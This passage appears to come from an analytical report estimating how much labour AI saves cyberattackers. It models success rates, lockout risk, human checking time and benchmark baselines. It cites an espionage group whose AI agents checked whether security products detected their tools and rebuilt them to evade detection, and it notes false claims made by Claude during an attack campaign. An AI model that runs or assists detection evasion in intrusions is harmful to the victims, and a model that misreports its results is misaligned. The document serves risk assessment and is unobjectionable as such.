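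Coordination further increases the labor per attempt. If six of the ten members carry out attacks and each attempt takes about five days, the group could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues thought that was too many for such a small group to manage and expected people to spend time waiting for one another, so they assumed three a week. Each attempt then takes up 10 person-days of the attackers' time, more than twice the 4.25 days of direct effort.

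All of these effort figures are assumptions. Murray and colleagues use public records of ransomware groups' victims to estimate that each affiliate (a group that carries out attacks using a larger gang's software) has about three to six victims a year. Such records rarely include failed attempts. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the nine experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities.

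### Do benchmark baselines include human failures?

Estimates of attacker effort often leave out failed attempts. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, to represent AI capability. They ranked the tasks by "first solve time", the time that the fastest human team took. They call this measure noisy, but it also biases labor estimates downward because it excludes slower teams and every team that gave up.

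Suppose 20 teams try a task. One solves it in two hours, another in four, and the other 18 give up after five hours each. The benchmark would record two hours, although the teams spent 96 hours to produce two solutions, or 48 per solution. These are team-hours, so a team of four would spend four times as many person-hours.

The right baseline depends on who would otherwise do the work. Two team-hours is reasonable if the attacker can hire the winning team. Forty-eight team-hours is closer if the attacker has to rely on an average entrant. For a novice who would never finish, no number of hours works as a baseline, because the AI provides a new ability instead of saving labor.

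BountyBench, the other benchmark the researchers used, contains real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs but has no reliable human measure of difficulty. The researchers ranked its tasks with a language model, partly by asking the model how long each task would take a person, and had a security expert check a subset of the ranking. RAND's trial with novices and technically trained people is more useful for measuring human difficulty because it recorded the participants who ran out of time.

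### When a failed attempt alerts the target

Unlike a simulated network, a real one may be patched or put under closer watch after a failed attempt. Let a be the chance that a failed attempt locks the attacker out for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends in a lockout with probability (1 − p)a, or leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of getting in before being locked out is

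p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If a is 20%, this chance is 88% at p = 0.6 but only 36% at p = 0.1. With unlimited tries and no risk of detection, both would be 100%. If every failure locks the attacker out, the chance is p.

This matters most to spies and others who want one particular target. A criminal who will accept any victim can move on, as the attacker in the AWS case did. If all targets are equally hard, the criminal still needs an average of 1/p attempts per success, but must prepare a new target after each lockout. The average number of lockouts per success is (1 − p)a/p, which is 0.13 at p = 0.6 and 1.8 at p = 0.1. If preparing each new target takes two hours, detection adds about 16 minutes per success at p = 0.6 and 3.6 hours at p = 0.1.

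Nobody has published a measured value of *a* for AI-run attacks, but attackers do seem to change their behavior to avoid detection. The security company Secureworks, cited by Murray and colleagues, found that ransomware groups' average time inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023, probably, it thought, because criminals wanted to lower their chance of detection. Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts. Some of the answers included the arguments that more attempts would expose attackers to more detection and that people would still have to validate the AI's output, but these answers aren't evidence of what attackers do.

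AI can also reduce the work that detection creates for an attacker. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognized its tools and rebuilt any that were recognized. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflow. An attacker's staff would otherwise have to rebuild a tool after each discovery. Automating this work doesn't restore access to a victim who has already closed the way in.

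### Converting a success rate into net hours

Take a 14-hour attack for which a person spends half an hour setting up each attempt. The person either doesn't have to check the result or spends three hours checking every attempt. If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds, GDPval's formula, with setup time in place of the model's running time, gives

net hours saved = 14 − (0.5 + R)/p,

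where R is the review time per attempt. The table adds a third possibility, in which a machine confirms access and a person spends three hours reviewing only the successful attempt. Its last column allows for human failures by raising the 14 hours to 23.8, using the ratio of 17 to 10 from the ransomware example.

| Success rate | Human checking | Net hours saved | Net hours saved, counting human failures |
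|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | None | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| p = 0.6 | 3 hours, success only | 10.2 | 20.0 |
| p = 0.6 | 3 hours per attempt | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| p = 0.1 | None | 9.0 | 18.8 |
| p = 0.1 | 3 hours, success only | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| p = 0.1 | 3 hours per attempt | −21.0 | −11.2 |

At p = 0.6, AI saves more than half of the 14 hours regardless of how the output is checked. At p = 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on whether a person has to review the failed attempts. Ten attempts take 5 hours of setup, and reviewing all ten takes another 30. Counting human failures improves the estimate for AI in every row, but not enough to make the last one positive.

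The "success only" rows are probably closest to an ordinary break-in, because a machine can confirm access but a person may still have to judge what that access is worth. An operation like the 2025 espionage campaign falls between those rows and a full check of every attempt, because its operators also had to approve steps and validate claims along the way.

Few of these inputs come from measurements.

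| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| 14 hours of expert work | AISI's estimate for its 32-step simulated attack |
| p = 0.6 | Measured: Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 runs, with no defenders |
| p = 0.1 | A guess at a much lower success rate, for example on a defended network |
| Half an hour of setup per attempt | A guess |
| 3 hours of checking | A guess |
| Human failures add 70% | An assumption by Murray and colleagues, applied here to a different kind of attack |
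| No lockouts | A simplification that favors the AI |

If, as guessed earlier, each failure has a 20% chance of causing a lockout and a new target takes two hours to prepare, lockouts would lower the saving at p = 0.1 with no checking from 9 hours to 5.4. The saving at p = 0.6 would hardly change.

The half hour of setup also excludes the time spent building the system that runs the attacks. If building it took 200 hours and the attacker broke into only ten targets, that time would cancel the saving in every row of the 14-hour column.

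The three-hour check may be much too long. At p = 0.1, the attacker saves time on the 14-hour task as long as checking takes less than 54 minutes per attempt. The operator times in Anthropic's two examples from 2025 were between 2 and 20 minutes. With 20 minutes of checking per attempt, the attacker would save 12.6 hours at p = 0.6 and 5.7 hours at p = 0.1. But those times cover reviewing and approving single stages, and an attack has several. They also may not include finding out which of Claude's claims were false.
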